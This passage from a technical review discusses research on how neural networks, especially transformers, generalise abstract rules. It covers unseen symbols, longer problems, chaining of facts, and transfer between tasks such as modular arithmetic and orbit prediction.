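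He had also tested whether prior training helps. A network first learned to copy all ten digits, and then learned to reverse their order using even numbers only. It still couldn't reverse odd numbers. By contrast, Geiger and colleagues found that prior training did help with a harder task, in which the network sees two pairs and decides whether both are "same" or both "different", rather than one of each. They took a network trained on simple equality and used it three times, once on each pair and once on the two results. It beat chance with no further training and was nearly perfect within 2,000 examples. A network that learned the task from scratch needed more than 20,000.

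This is evidence against the fourth premise as a general claim, since experience with one rule can help with another. But the researchers arranged the three copies by hand and gave them the same weights, so the result depends on shared weights as well as on prior training. They also report the best of many training settings, which shows that such learning is possible but not that it is typical. People in comparable experiments usually see between a few dozen and a few hundred examples, so if the first premise is about learning from that few, these results don't fully address it.

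Random embeddings also help only with rules about sameness. With an unseen symbol for 4, a network could tell that the two inputs of 4 + 4 match, but a random list of numbers doesn't indicate that 2 + 4 = 1 modulo 5. The network would have to learn that from other facts about 4, such as 1 + 3 = 4, and could do so only if it used the same embedding for 4 as an input and as an answer. Without such facts, we can learn less about a network from a failure on 2 + 4 than from a failure on 0 + 4, where it only has to copy the 4.

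### Template tasks

*When can transformers reason with abstract symbols?* (Boix-Adserà, Saremi and colleagues, 2023) gives a general definition of rules that depend only on which symbols match. A template is a string with placeholders, where different placeholders must stand for different symbols. A template task assigns a label to each template. The same/different task has two templates, αα with the label +1 and αβ with the label −1. A network trained on AA, BB, AB and BA passes if it gives +1 to CC and −1 to CD.

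They prove that ordinary multilayer perceptrons never learn to apply a rule to symbols unseen in training, however much data they have. In their setup, the input has a separate on/off value for each symbol in each position. The string CC has no "on" values in common with AA or AB, so the network has no basis for labelling it "same", like AA, rather than "different", like AB. Geiger and colleagues also used a multilayer perceptron, but their result doesn't contradict the proof, because they represented each symbol by the same list of numbers in both positions.

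A transformer can succeed because attention compares the symbols in a string with one another. The comparisons can be written as a grid with a 1 wherever two positions hold the same symbol:

| String | First position | Second position |
|---|---|---|
| CC, first position | 1 | 1 |
| CC, second position | 1 | 1 |
| CD, first position | 1 | 0 |
| CD, second position | 0 | 1 |

The grid for CC is identical to the grid for AA, so a rule that uses only the grid applies to every symbol. Boix-Adserà and colleagues prove that a sufficiently wide one-layer transformer can learn any template task whose labels are numbers. With n training examples, its error on any matching string, including one with unseen symbols, is at most

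C√(log(1/δ)/n) + C√(1/ρ)

with probability at least 1 − δ − e^(−cn), where C and c are constants that depend on the task and the design. The quantity ρ measures the diversity of the symbols. For the same/different task with m equally common symbols, it is at least m/2. More examples reduce only the first term, and reducing the second tenfold takes a hundred times as many symbols. This may be part of the difficulty for networks that learn a single operation table, since even a large table has only a few hundred symbols.

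### When the answer is a symbol

The theorem covers only numerical labels, so it does not apply to the rule 0 + α = α, whose answer is a symbol. It also does not apply to copying, where a network might train on A → A, B → B and C → C and then be tested on D. Boix-Adserà and colleagues found that transformers get worse at copying unseen symbols as the embedding dimension grows, and proved a related result for the start of training.

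To see why, suppose that each symbol has a random embedding e of length 1, which serves for both input and output. The network's score for answering D when the input is D is

e_D · M e_D

where M is a grid of parameters. Training on A → A mainly adds a multiple of the grid e_A e_Aᵀ to M, which raises the score for A by that multiple. It raises the score for D only by that multiple times (e_A · e_D)², the square of the overlap between the two embeddings. For random embeddings with d numbers each, this square averages 1/d. That is about 0.06 for 16 numbers and 0.002 for 512, so in a wide network, learning to copy A does almost nothing for D.

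The researchers solve this by replacing M with M + bI, where b is a single trainable number and I is the grid with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Raising b increases the score for copying by the same amount for every symbol, whether or not it appeared in training. This avoids the problem Marcus described, because all symbols share the same b and every example trains it.

A similar parameter, a, makes it easier for an attention head to find matching symbols. With these changes, transformers needed about a tenth as much data on several template tasks. The changes add only 288 parameters to GPT-2, a language model with 117 million. On one set of Wikipedia text, they lowered perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts the next word, from 64.00 to 60.46, and on a larger set from 16.83 to 16.40.

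### Networks designed to compare

Other researchers have gone further and restricted a network so that it has little except comparisons to work with. Webb, Sinha and Cohen (2020), in *Emergent Symbols through Binding in External Memory*, built a network with two parts that don't exchange information directly. An encoder turns each image into a list of numbers. A controller, which never receives these lists, produces a list of its own, called a key, and the memory stores the key next to the image's numbers. The steps for a new image are as follows:

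1. The memory compares the new image with every stored image.
2. It returns a blend of the stored keys, weighted towards the closest matches.
3. It adds a confidence value that is higher the better the match.
4. The controller uses the key and the confidence value to choose its next step.

In the same/different task, the controller gets its first key back whether or not the two images match, but with high confidence if they match and low confidence if they don't. These signals are much the same whichever symbols the images show, so what the controller learns from one pair applies to any other. When Webb and colleagues removed the confidence value, performance on this task fell, as one would expect.

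The experiments used 100 images of different characters, some of which were withheld from training. The four tasks were to judge whether two images were the same or different, to match pairs by whether their two images were the same, to find the missing member of a set of three, and to continue patterns such as ABA. The network scored at least 95% on all four, even with 95 of the 100 images withheld. In the same/different task it did so with 98 withheld, which left only two images and four training problems. A transformer and a network that processes all pairs of inputs also generalised to new images in some tasks, but no rival design did so in the most extreme conditions.

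External memory alone doesn't explain the result. *A Memory-Augmented Neural Network Model of Abstract Rule Learning* (2020) compares the network with a neural Turing machine, which also has an external memory but keeps everything in a single store. On unfamiliar images, the neural Turing machine did only slightly better than a recurrent network with no external memory, while the network with separate keys generalised perfectly.

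In *The Relational Bottleneck as an Inductive Bias for Efficient Abstraction*, Webb, Frankland and colleagues (2023) group this network with others under the name "relational bottleneck" and propose them as models of how people acquire abstract concepts. *A Relational Inductive Bias for Dimensional Abstraction in Neural Networks* (2024) reports that the same restriction can also lead a network to represent the features of its inputs separately.

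### Learned or built in

In the network with external memory, the memory compares images from the first step of training, so the network did not have to discover sameness. Its designers write that the capacity to bind variables to values is "explicitly built into" it. The network learned how to use the results of the comparisons, for instance that ABA requires a return to the first item. The keys it wrote for unfamiliar images closely resembled those from training, so they seem to stand for roles such as "first item" rather than particular images.

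The same design choice probably makes the network bad at arithmetic. Apart from any similarity between the symbols' encodings, the controller receives 2, 4 and 2, 3 only as pairs of different symbols, so it would have little information from which to learn that the first pair adds up to 1 modulo 5 and the second to 0. The network's designers leave open whether the strict separation limits the rules it can learn.

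A standard transformer has less built in, but the theorem of Boix-Adserà and colleagues holds even if training changes only the last layer and leaves the attention at its random starting values. A random transformer therefore already produces the comparisons, and training only has to find which of them predict the label. In their experiments, training the last layer alone also worked, though it took more examples and more passes through them.

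Training can also strengthen the comparisons. Some attention heads in GPT-2 developed strong diagonals during training, like those the added parameters supply. The trained GPT-2 also did better than a randomly initialised copy at learning to tell the template αβα from αββ. The researchers suggest that the diagonals may be the reason, but they didn't test this by removing them.

Geiger and colleagues' simplest network is the strongest candidate for having learned sameness, because no part of it compares anything before training. It needed over 1,000 examples to find weights that do so, while the network with external memory needed only four. But the simplest network still relied on each symbol having the same list of numbers in both positions. The researchers doubt that it matters much whether the trained network is called symbolic, since it could have parts that play the same causal role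 as symbols without any explicit operators. It matters more for Marcus, because a network that implements variables supports his view of the mind instead of refuting it.

Recent experiments with groups are consistent with this. In the tables of Kvinge and colleagues, every symbol kept one meaning, so their networks could do well by storing facts about each symbol and did not need to rely on comparisons. Todd and colleagues reshuffled their tokens, which made such facts useless, and their network learned to use the identity element. However, all 16 tokens had occurred in training. A seventeenth would have an embedding that had never been used as an input in training, and giving it as an answer would raise the same copying problem as D.

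## Longer problems and new combinations

Longer problems and new combinations of operations both use familiar symbols. To solve a longer problem, a network has to repeat a step more times than it did in training. A new combination, such as 2 + 4 − 3, requires the network to produce the result of one operation in a form that another operation can use.

### Why a procedure can fail beyond the trained length

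An ordinary transformer has a fixed number of layers, each with its own parameters. If every step of a calculation takes one layer, eight layers allow at most eight steps. Some long problems have shortcuts. For example, a network can compute a plain sum modulo p by adding several angles at once instead of going number by number. A calculation that feeds each result into the next sum or product is harder to shorten. Even a network with enough layers may fail on longer problems, because if no training problem has a fourth step, no layer learns to carry one out. Training can therefore produce a procedure that works at every trained length but has no general way to repeat a step.

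Altabaa, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Transformers via Recursive Latent Space Reasoning*, tested this with linked equations modulo 23. A small problem of this kind, with its solution, looks like this:

x₇ = 20, x₄₂ = 2, x₈₈ = 6

x₂₃ = x₇ + x₄₂ = 22

x₉₁ = x₄₂ + x₈₈ = 8

x₁₀₁ = x₂₃ · x₉₁ = 15

The variables are the nodes of a graph, and this one has six nodes on three levels. The researchers trained networks on graphs of up to 32 nodes and tested them on graphs of up to 128. They counted a graph as solved only if every value was right. A network that gets 99% of nodes right, with independent errors, would therefore solve 72% of 32-node graphs but only 28% of 128-node graphs. So the score can fall on larger graphs either because occasional errors add up or because the network's procedure has stopped working.

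Transformers trained to output all the values directly solved only small graphs, even within the training range. Altabaa and colleagues trained others to write out their steps one node at a time, such as "x₁₀₁ = x₂₃ · x₉₁ = 22 · 8 = 15". This removes the limit of fixed depth, because the network runs through all its layers again for each symbol it writes and can reread its earlier results. These networks were nearly perfect on graphs of up to 32 nodes, and the best still did well at 40, but none was reliable beyond that. Some still copied the equations correctly but got the values wrong, so copying errors can't explain all the failures.

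Longer inputs also make it harder to find the right symbol. An attention head divides a total weight of 1 among the positions it can read. If the right position scores 5 points more than each of the other n − 1, its share is

e⁵ / (e⁵ + n − 1)

This falls from 60% with 100 positions to 27% with 400. In the networks that answered directly, attention spread out more as the input grew.

Results also depend on how a network represents the order of its symbols. One common method trains a separate list of numbers for each position. Positions beyond the longest training problem then have untrained lists, which causes the same difficulty as an unseen symbol. Relative encodings instead use the distance between two symbols, so a familiar pattern looks much the same further along. A network can also have no encoding and infer order because each position can read only earlier ones. Altabaa and colleagues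 found that, among networks that wrote out their steps, those with no encoding did best and the others failed beyond the training range. In their own design, however, a relative encoding was by far the best.

### A transformer that repeats its layers

Their design applies the same small block of layers over and over. It has four components:

1. **Repetition.** Each pass through the block works out one more level of the graph, and the number of passes grows with the number of levels.
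2. **Targets for every pass.** After pass t, training penalises errors in every value that t steps are enough to compute. In the example, x₇ counts from the first pass, x₂₃ from the second and x₁₀₁ from the third.
3. **Discrete states.** After each pass, the network turns its activations into definite symbols, such as the value 22 for x₂₃, and embeds those symbols afresh for the next pass.
4. **Error correction.** During training, the researchers occasionally replace stored values with wrong ones, so that the network learns to repair them.

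Altabaa and colleagues compared the full design with networks that lacked some of the components:

| Network | Result |
|---|---|
| Direct answers, with separate layers or a fixed number of repetitions | Solves only small graphs |
| Written-out steps | Nearly perfect up to 32 nodes, good up to about 40 |
| Repetition and targets | Better than written-out steps, but declines slowly as graphs grow |
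| Repetition, targets and discrete states | Much better on large graphs |
| All four components | Nearly perfect up to 128 nodes |

The researchers attribute the slow decline without discrete states to noise that builds up with each pass. For example, if each pass shifts a stored value by 0.1 in the same direction, after six passes the value is off by 0.6 and closer to the next whole number than to the correct one. Rounding after every pass would remove each shift before it could grow.

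Error correction helped only when the block had four layers instead of two, perhaps because the network must find and repair a mistake before it takes the next step. Error correction may improve reliability more than it raises the best achievable performance, since a two-layer network without it solved 99.98% of the test graphs in the best of several training runs.

The comparison is less informative about the first two components. The networks that answered directly had neither targets for intermediate steps nor a number of passes that grows with the problem, so we can't tell how much each contributes alone. The targets can't be enough, since the networks that wrote out their steps had them too.

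Altabaa and colleagues then examined the best two-layer network. Its first layer copies the names of the variables in an equation, and its second uses those names to fetch their values from earlier equations. The last part of the block adds the values using Fourier features. This method doesn't depend on the size of the graph, because the network uses the same lookup and addition at every level.

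However, the researchers supplied much of the procedure, including the idea of solving the problem level by level. They also chose the order of the steps, the number of passes and the kinds of symbol that a state could contain. The network had to learn to carry out one step precisely enough that it would still work when repeated many times.

### Comparing facts and chaining them

A network can fail at even a two-step problem if it has never used the facts involved as part of a chain. In 2 + 4 + 3 modulo 5, for example, the intermediate result 1 links the facts 2 + 4 = 1 and 1 + 3 = 4, but it appears in neither the question nor the answer.

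Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokking of Implicit Reasoning in Transformers*, studied this structure with randomly generated facts, which a network can only memorise because they follow no rule. The facts resemble "Barack's wife is Michelle" and "Michelle was born in 1964", which together give the year Barack's wife was born. The researchers trained an eight-layer transformer on 40,000 such facts about 2,000 entities, along with questions that chain two facts. The network had to answer without writing down the middle entity. They left 5% of the facts out of the chained training questions, so the network learned these facts only individually.

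The network fitted its training data after about 14,000 steps. Until then, it answered at most 9.2% of new questions about the unreserved facts correctly. After roughly 50 times as much training, it got almost all of them right. On questions that chain two reserved facts, it showed no sign of generalising even after 2 million steps. Larger networks with 24 or 36 layers learned in fewer steps but also failed to generalise to these questions, so size wasn't the obstacle.

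The same kind of network succeeded at comparing two facts, such as the ages of two people. It again generalised long after memorising its training examples, but this time it handled reserved facts too.

To explain the difference, Wang and colleagues replaced activations with those from a slightly different question and checked whether the answer changed. In the chaining network, the lower layers look up the first fact and pass on the middle entity, and the upper layers look up the second fact. The network can therefore use a fact in the second step only if the upper layers also store it. They never learn the reserved facts, because no training question uses those facts as a second step. On questions that required a reserved fact in the second step, the activations between the two stages still identified the right middle entity, so the network completed the first step and failed at the second.

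In the comparison network, the lower layers look up both ages in parallel and the upper layers only compare them. So the network needs only one copy of each fact, whether or not the fact was reserved.

In a harder version of the comparison task, the researchers left the reserved facts out of training and supplied only some comparisons that involved them. The network still answered 99.3% of the test questions correctly. It had inferred most of the missing values without being trained to do so.

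### Using the same layers for both steps

If the upper layers lack the facts, one remedy is to run the lower layers twice. Wang and colleagues tried this by giving the first four and last four layers the same parameters. The network then began to chain reserved facts, though it learned to do so much more slowly than with the other facts.

Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026), in *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, studied the remedy more thoroughly with a four-layer block. With one pass through the block, the network failed on reserved facts. With two passes it learned to chain them in about 7,000 epochs, and with four in about 2,000. An ordinary eight-layer transformer, which is as deep as two passes, never got any of these questions right, so the gain came from reusing the layers rather than from added depth.

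Repetition also helped with longer chains. Kohli and colleagues trained networks on chains up to a certain length, then tested them on longer ones with more passes. Training worked best when the number of passes varied at random, typically between two and eight, rather than staying fixed. This setup gives the network less help than that of Altabaa and colleagues, because the number of passes contains no information about the length of the problem. But too many passes made the answers worse, which limited the length of chain the networks could handle. These networks carry continuous activations from one pass to the next, so accumulated noise might be part of the reason.

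*DiscoLoop* (2026) found that repetition was not enough even for two facts: a network with two passes became able to chain reserved facts, but its accuracy stayed far from perfect. The paper attributes the errors to how the first pass represents the middle entity. When the network learns a single fact, the lookup starts from the entity's embedding. In a chained question, the second lookup starts from the activations produced by the first. If these differ from the embedding, the layers may fail to retrieve the right fact even though they contain it. Correcting the activations at the middle entity nearly closed the gap in accuracy, with no further training.

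Writing out the steps avoids the mismatch, because the network writes the middle entity as an ordinary symbol and then reads it back in. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that Yao and colleagues reached nearly 100% on reserved facts this way, whereas the paper's own network with repeated layers did not. *Are Transformers Able to Reason by Connecting Separated Knowledge in Training Data?* (2025) points out, citing an earlier analysis of storage capacity, that the network also no longer needs two copies of each fact. However, someone has to supply the intermediate steps for training. The discrete states of Altabaa and colleagues work similarly, except that the symbols stay inside the network.

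Grokking, a delayed rise in accuracy, doesn't guarantee that a network can chain facts in general. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) finds that networks can grok without acquiring a generalising circuit, and can acquire one without grokking. Wang and colleagues think that before the rise, the network mostly links questions directly to memorised answers. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?*, which studied networks with shared layers, instead reports that these networks already follow the same reasoning path on familiar data as they do later, and that grokking fits the memorised facts into this path.

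### Joining variables to addition

The chained facts are all of one kind, so a network can use the same lookup twice. *Assign and Add* (Exoo, Bietti and Sous, 2026) tested whether a small transformer can combine two different operations, looking up a variable and adding modulo 59. In a typical problem, the network is given c = 1, f = 17 and a = 42 and must compute f + 19, which is 36. The final sum contains zero, one or two variables, depending on the problem.

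Exoo and colleagues held out about 30% of the 3,481 possible sums from training in every form, so if 1 + 3 was missing, c + 3 with c = 1 was missing too. They also let certain variables appear in only one position in the sum, so the network might see 14 + b but never b + 14. After training, the network correctly answered 99.4% of test problems with held-out sums and 99.6% of those with variables in new positions.

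The transformer has only two attention layers, with one head each, followed by a single multilayer perceptron. In the first layer, each assigned number receives the name of its variable, and the equals sign receives the names in the sum. The second layer matches the names and retrieves the numbers. The perceptron then adds them using Fourier features. Its input is almost the same whether a number came from a variable or was already in the sum, so the same addition circuit handles both cases. When the researchers gave this circuit the two numbers directly, it was right on 99.94% of all pairs.

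The test on held-out sums is somewhat easier than it looks, because the perceptron receives the two numbers' lists added together, so training on 3 + 1 is practically training on 1 + 3 as well. If the researchers held out each ordered pair independently, about 70% of the held-out sums appeared in training in reverse order. The network's 99.4% accuracy is well above that, so it must also have computed sums that were missing from training in both orders.

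The network learned to add plain numbers during roughly the first 5,000 steps, then quickly learned to look up the values of variables. It took about 14,500 steps to begin handling the variable b in a position where b had never occurred. A second run went through the same stages at different times, and a different variable caused the late difficulty. Exoo and colleagues also prove that, for a simplified network that can already add, a single training step on sums with one variable mainly strengthens the matching of names. But their detailed analysis covers only one training run, and the sum is always at the same place in the input.

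### Skills learned in an unexpected order

*Shattered Compositionality* gives reason to doubt that networks usually combine the parts of a task this neatly. It tracked transformers learning to add four numbers of up to three digits. The school method starts with the units because carries move to the left. The networks learned the thousands digit first and the units digit last, even when they had to write the answer from the units to the thousands. In multiplication by a single digit, they learned the outer digits first and the middle digits last.

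The paper attributes this order to what a network can predict from a single digit. The hundreds digit of one number helps to predict the thousands digit of the sum, but the units digit of one number doesn't help to predict the units digit of the sum, because the other three numbers make every result equally likely. The network learns the easier correlation first, and what it learns seems to make the lower digits learnable. When the researchers replaced the thousands digit in the training answers with a random one, the network mostly failed to learn the lower digits. It also failed when the answers were correct but errors in the thousands digit didn't count, so the random digits can't be the main cause of the failure.

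An odd learning order isn't a fault in itself. A network that learns the digits in reverse may still end up with a correct procedure, and the networks that wrote their answers in the usual direction learned faster than those that wrote them backwards. The paper has better evidence of harm in tasks where two partly learned skills interfere. A network learning to compare four-digit numbers soon did well on pairs that differed only in the thousands digit. It then got worse at these pairs for a while as it learned to answer "=", apparently because their other three digits matched.

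In sorting, some interference remained at the end of training. The researchers built two kinds of test list around numbers that differ in their hundreds and units digits:

| Test list | Order by hundreds digit | Order by units digit | Mixing errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1000, 6582, 6689, 9999 | 6582 first | 6582 first | 3.61% |
| 1000, 6589, 6682, 9999 | 6589 first | 6682 first | 6.63% |

A mixing error combines digits from different numbers, for example by writing 6582 and 6689 when the list contained 6589 and 6682. The total error on ordinary test lists was only 1.7%. Once the hundreds digits differ, the units digits should not affect the order, but the network made nearly twice as many mixing errors when the units digits implied the opposite order. The low error rates suggest that the network uses a mostly correct procedure, which irrelevant digits can still disrupt.

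Larger networks, with up to 100 million parameters, also learned the higher digits of a sum first, as did a pretrained language model with about a billion parameters. Training on written-out steps changed the course of learning but didn't produce the order taught in school. The researchers also lengthened 50 word problems with one to six extra clauses, each adding a number to the final sum. All ten open language models were less accurate on the longer problems, often because they left out a number or counted it twice. These errors resemble the mixing errors in sorting but may have a different cause.

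### What lets separately learned parts combine

The experiments suggest that a shared format, reuse of the same layers and practice in joining the parts help networks solve new combinations. Wang and colleagues' chaining network found the right middle entity but couldn't access the second fact, because it couldn't reuse the layers that stored that fact. The network in *DiscoLoop* reused its layers but often passed on the middle entity in the wrong form. Exoo and colleagues' network had only one addition circuit, which received variables and plain numbers in the same form. Reuse doesn't always require running the layers repeatedly, since in comparison tasks the same layers can look up both facts at once.

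Even a network with a suitable design needs enough training examples of the right kind. Exoo and colleagues varied how often sums with two variables occurred in training, and found that the network needed about one two-variable sum for every five plain sums to handle them in general. It also had to be trained on about a quarter of all number pairs, which is similar to the thresholds for a single addition table.

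For chained facts, Wang and colleagues found that the speed of generalisation depended on the ratio of chained questions to single facts, not on the total amount of data. They present this as a correction to the idea of a critical data size. But the ratio is nearly another measure of coverage. Each entity has 20 facts, about 19 of which can be used for chaining, so only about 19 chained questions exist for each fact. A ratio of 7.2 therefore covers about 38% of the possible chained questions, and a ratio of 18 covers about 95%. At a ratio of 18, the network reached 96.7% on new questions before it had finished fitting its training data.

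When the layers had separate parameters, practice with some facts didn't carry over to others. Wang and colleagues found zero accuracy on reserved facts at every ratio they tried. *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (2025) cites a similar explanation for the success on unreserved facts, which is that their middle entities had already appeared in chained training questions. When the layers share parameters, the network can learn to join facts from one set and then do the same with another.

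The cause of the problem in sorting is less clear, because *Shattered Compositionality* didn't examine the circuits involved. One difference is that the network in *Assign and Add* could learn addition separately from plain sums, while every sorting example required all the skills at once. The researchers suggest training component skills before combining them, but haven't yet tested whether this would prevent the interference.

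## Carrying what was learned to a different task

A network that has learned to add can solve longer sums by repeating what it already does, because the task is the same. A different task has different answers, and earlier training can make the new task easier or harder to learn.

To show transfer, meaning that the first task helped with the second, researchers must compare the network with a fresh one of the same design, trained on the second task with the same data and the same amount of computation. Suppose a network that can add modulo 97 learns to subtract in 2,000 steps. The earlier training helped if a fresh network needs 10,000 steps, but interfered if a fresh network needs only 500. To find out whether the earlier training saved effort overall, researchers must also count the computation it used.

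Researchers test for transfer in three main ways. They can freeze part of a trained network and train only the rest on the new task, which shows what the frozen part contributes. They can fine-tune the whole network by continuing its training on examples of the new task. Or they can use in-context learning, which means putting a few examples in the prompt and leaving every parameter unchanged. In-context learning is the most demanding, because the network must already have a procedure for working out a new rule.

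### From one operation to another

In *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024), Furuta, Minegishi and colleagues reused parts of one-layer transformers that had grokked addition, subtraction or multiplication modulo 97. They froze either the embedding or the layers between the embedding and the output, and trained the remaining parameters on a new operation. The table gives the smallest coverage at which each network generalised. A dash means it never did, and 30% is the lowest coverage in the comparison.

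| New operation | Fresh network | Addition embedding | Addition layers | Multiplication embedding | Multiplication layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2a + b | 50% | 30% | 30% | – | 30% |
| ab + b | 50% | – | 30% | 40% | 30% |
| (a + b)² | 30% | 30% | 30% | 80% | 30% |
| (a + b)³ | 30% | 30% | – | – | – |
| a² + ab + b² | 80% | 90% | – | 70% | – |
| a³ + ab | 90% | – | – | – | – |

Reuse helped networks learn the simplest formulas but mostly hindered learning of the harder ones. Reusing an embedding from addition made multiplication harder to learn, and vice versa, even at 90% coverage. But reusing the layers from either operation sped up learning of the other.

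Furuta and colleagues suggest that the layers transfer because the order of the inputs doesn't matter in addition or multiplication. *The Discrete-Log Clock* offers a more specific reason. If networks multiply by adding exponents as angles on a circle, both operations need layers that add angles, and the same layers can do this whatever the angles represent. The embeddings must differ, because they have to place the numbers round the circle in counting order for addition and in order of their exponents for multiplication.

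A trained embedding can be worse than a random one for a new task. Furuta and colleagues found that networks still learned all three basic operations when the embedding stayed at its random starting values. With 128 numbers per symbol, 97 random embeddings almost certainly point in independent directions, so a later layer can rearrange them however it needs. An embedding trained on addition concentrates on a few sines and cosines, so a later layer probably has much less freedom to rearrange it.

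The contrast between (a + b)² and (a + b)³ is puzzling at first, because both depend only on a + b, which the addition layers already compute. One possible explanation is that a number and its negative have the same square and the same cosine at every frequency, so the output layer can give them the same output by ignoring the sines. The numbers 1, 35 and 61 have the same cube modulo 97, but they have no such simple relation on the circle.

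Failure in this experiment doesn't prove that two operations have nothing in common. The network failed even when the researchers froze layers that had learned subtraction and trained a new embedding and output for subtraction itself. Those layers had already solved the task with their original embedding, so a solution existed, but training did not find it.

Training on several operations at once also had mixed effects. Networks could learn addition, subtraction and multiplication together, but they needed more than the 30% coverage that was enough for each operation alone. By contrast, adding a² + b² and (a + b)² to the training data helped networks generalise on a² + ab + b². This combination is especially favourable because the harder formula is half the sum of the two easier ones. The mixture also contained more examples overall, so similarity between the tasks may not explain the whole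 gain.

### New functions from examples in the prompt

He, Doshi and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to grok*, tested in-context learning with functions of the form

z = ax + by (mod 29)

There are 841 of these functions, one for each choice of the coefficients a and b. The researchers trained transformers on sequences of up to 32 examples of one function, where each example consisted of x, y and z. The network had to predict every z without being given a or b. The researchers excluded some functions and some pairs of inputs from training.

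A six-layer network could handle unseen functions once it had trained on at least 256 of the 841 in the family, or about 30%. Many networks need similar coverage of a single operation table. With fewer functions, a network could still learn to recognise which of its training functions a prompt contained and apply it to new inputs, but it could not handle unseen functions.

The researchers identified two methods for new functions. Take 2x + 3y modulo 5, and suppose the prompt shows that (1, 2) gives 3 and (1, 0) gives 2. For the question (2, 4), it is enough to notice that both inputs are twice those of the first example, so the answer is 2 × 3 = 1. He and colleagues call this ratio matching. The question (0, 1) isn't a multiple of either example, but it is a combination of both:

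(0, 1) = 3 · (1, 2) + 2 · (1, 0), so z = 3 · 3 + 2 · 2 = 3

This method, modular regression, does not require working out the coefficients. Two examples are enough in principle, as long as neither is a multiple of the other. Ratio matching needs many more because there are 30 possible ratios between the inputs modulo 29, so ten random examples would cover only about 29% of questions.

Two-layer networks relied on ratio matching even after many examples. Four-layer networks began with ratio matching, then switched to modular regression as the prompt grew, which brought them close to perfect accuracy. Both sizes had learned to multiply, so the researchers attribute the difference to the smaller network's difficulty with adding examples together.

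More depth also had a drawback, because with 256 training functions the six-layer network learned to handle new functions and then lost that ability as training continued. This is the reverse of grokking, since further training replaced a general method with memorised functions. The four-layer network kept the ability, as did the six-layer network when it was trained on more functions. A single test at the end of training could therefore miss an ability that the network had earlier.

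The training data needed careful arrangement. The researchers chose functions in groups of four that shared coefficients, gave every function equal weight in each batch, and used the same inputs for all of them. With randomly assembled batches, the networks failed to learn any of the functions. The network learned a method for linear functions modulo 29, but all the test functions had the same form as the training functions, so the results are no evidence that it could work out x² + y from a prompt.

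### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, present some of the best evidence that accurate prediction need not produce transferable concepts. They trained a transformer on the positions of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. With 109 million parameters it is large by the standards of this literature, and its predictions for new systems were almost perfect. Newton's law of gravitation explains such orbits by a force

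F = G · m₁ · m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. If the network had learned to predict orbits by way of this law, a little fine-tuning should be enough for it to output the force.

The researchers fine-tuned the network on 1% of the forces in our own solar system, and its predictions for the rest were poor. They then used more simulated systems and searched for a formula that fitted the network's predictions. The search found a different formula for each of five samples, including one in which the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19 · m₁)). A simple method given the true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law from the same kind of data.

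Vafa and colleagues largely allowed for one way the task could have been unfair. The force on a planet depends on its mass, but the network could not have inferred that mass from positions alone, because it hardly affects the planet's path around a much heavier sun. In the test on our solar system, they rescaled the forces for each planet, which removes the effect of its mass. In the larger test, they included two force values from every test orbit in the training data. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, which both move noticeably, and again found a formula unlike Newton's.

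Comparing the network with a method that knows the true state shows how far it falls short of Newton's law, but testing whether pretraining helped at all requires comparing it with a network that was not pretrained. The researchers made that second comparison in two other settings, the board game Othello and a walk along a line with five positions. In both, different sequences of moves can lead to the same board or position. They assigned a random label of 0 or 1 to each board or position, fine-tuned the network on 100 labelled examples, and examined its guesses for other sequences. They repeated this with 100 sets of labels.

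A network that has learned the structure should give the same label to sequences that end in the same state, and often different labels to sequences that end in different states. The researchers scored both on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. For the walk, pretraining raised a transformer's score for treating equal states alike from 0.27 to 0.48, but lowered its score for telling different states apart from 0.74 to 0.68. It raised both scores for an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, the first from 0.46 to 0.78 and the second from 0.72 to 0.92. So pretraining produced some useful structure in this simple case. In Othello, pretraining left the transformer's first score at about 0.70 and lowered its second from 0.84 to 0.62.

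The Othello networks seem to have kept mainly the information needed to predict legal moves. When the researchers fine-tuned one to output the whole board, it often produced a wrong board that had exactly the right legal moves. This fits Kvinge and colleagues' rule of thumb that a network captures a concept when the concept simplifies its task. A network can treat two boards with the same legal moves alike during pretraining, but not when its new task is to determine who has more pieces.

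*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) argues that the orbit network failed because of how it received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and represented each interval with an arbitrary symbol, so the network had to learn from scratch which positions were close together. Liu and colleagues examined the network's embeddings and found only a rough map of space. They then trained transformers on the coordinates themselves, adding noise so that the networks would learn to tolerate their own errors.

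What a network learned also depended on how many past positions it was given. With 100, linear probes recovered the dimensions of the elliptical orbit almost perfectly but the force less well. With only two, they recovered the force better than the dimensions. The researchers call the first network Keplerian, after the astronomer who described orbits as ellipses, and the second Newtonian. The Keplerian network made more accurate predictions, so training a network to predict well doesn't necessarily produce the representation a physicist would prefer.

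This is a plausible diagnosis, but it doesn't answer the challenge from Vafa and colleagues. Liu and colleagues used probes and did not test their networks on new tasks. A probe could also find the force too easily here. For short time steps Δt, and for a planet of unit mass, the force is approximately

(next position − 2 · current position + previous position) / Δt²

A network that represents two positions and accurately predicts the third has almost everything a linear probe needs to recover the force. The network might represent the force separately, or the probe might be computing it from the three positions. A better test would be to fine-tune this network on a new problem that involves forces and compare it with a network trained on that problem from scratch.

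### Warming up on simple rules

Researchers have also found transfer between tasks that seem to have little in common. In *Intelligence at the Edge of Chaos*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2024) trained networks on elementary cellular automata, which are rows of zeros and ones in which each cell changes according to its own value and those of its two neighbours. A rule sets the cell's new value for each of the eight possible patterns of three cells, so there are 2⁸ = 256 rules. Some rules soon produce a uniform row, some produce repeating patterns, and others produce complicated or chaotic ones.

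The researchers trained a separate copy of GPT-2 on each of several rules. They then froze each network and trained only new input and output layers on grid puzzles and chess moves. Networks that had learned rules with more complex behaviour generally needed less training on the puzzles and predicted chess moves more accurately. Networks trained on some chaotic rules did worse, perhaps because the patterns were too hard to predict. Since the networks differed only in the rule they had learned, general effects of training can't explain these differences. On the puzzles, the gain was mostly in speed, as networks usually became almost perfect with enough training.

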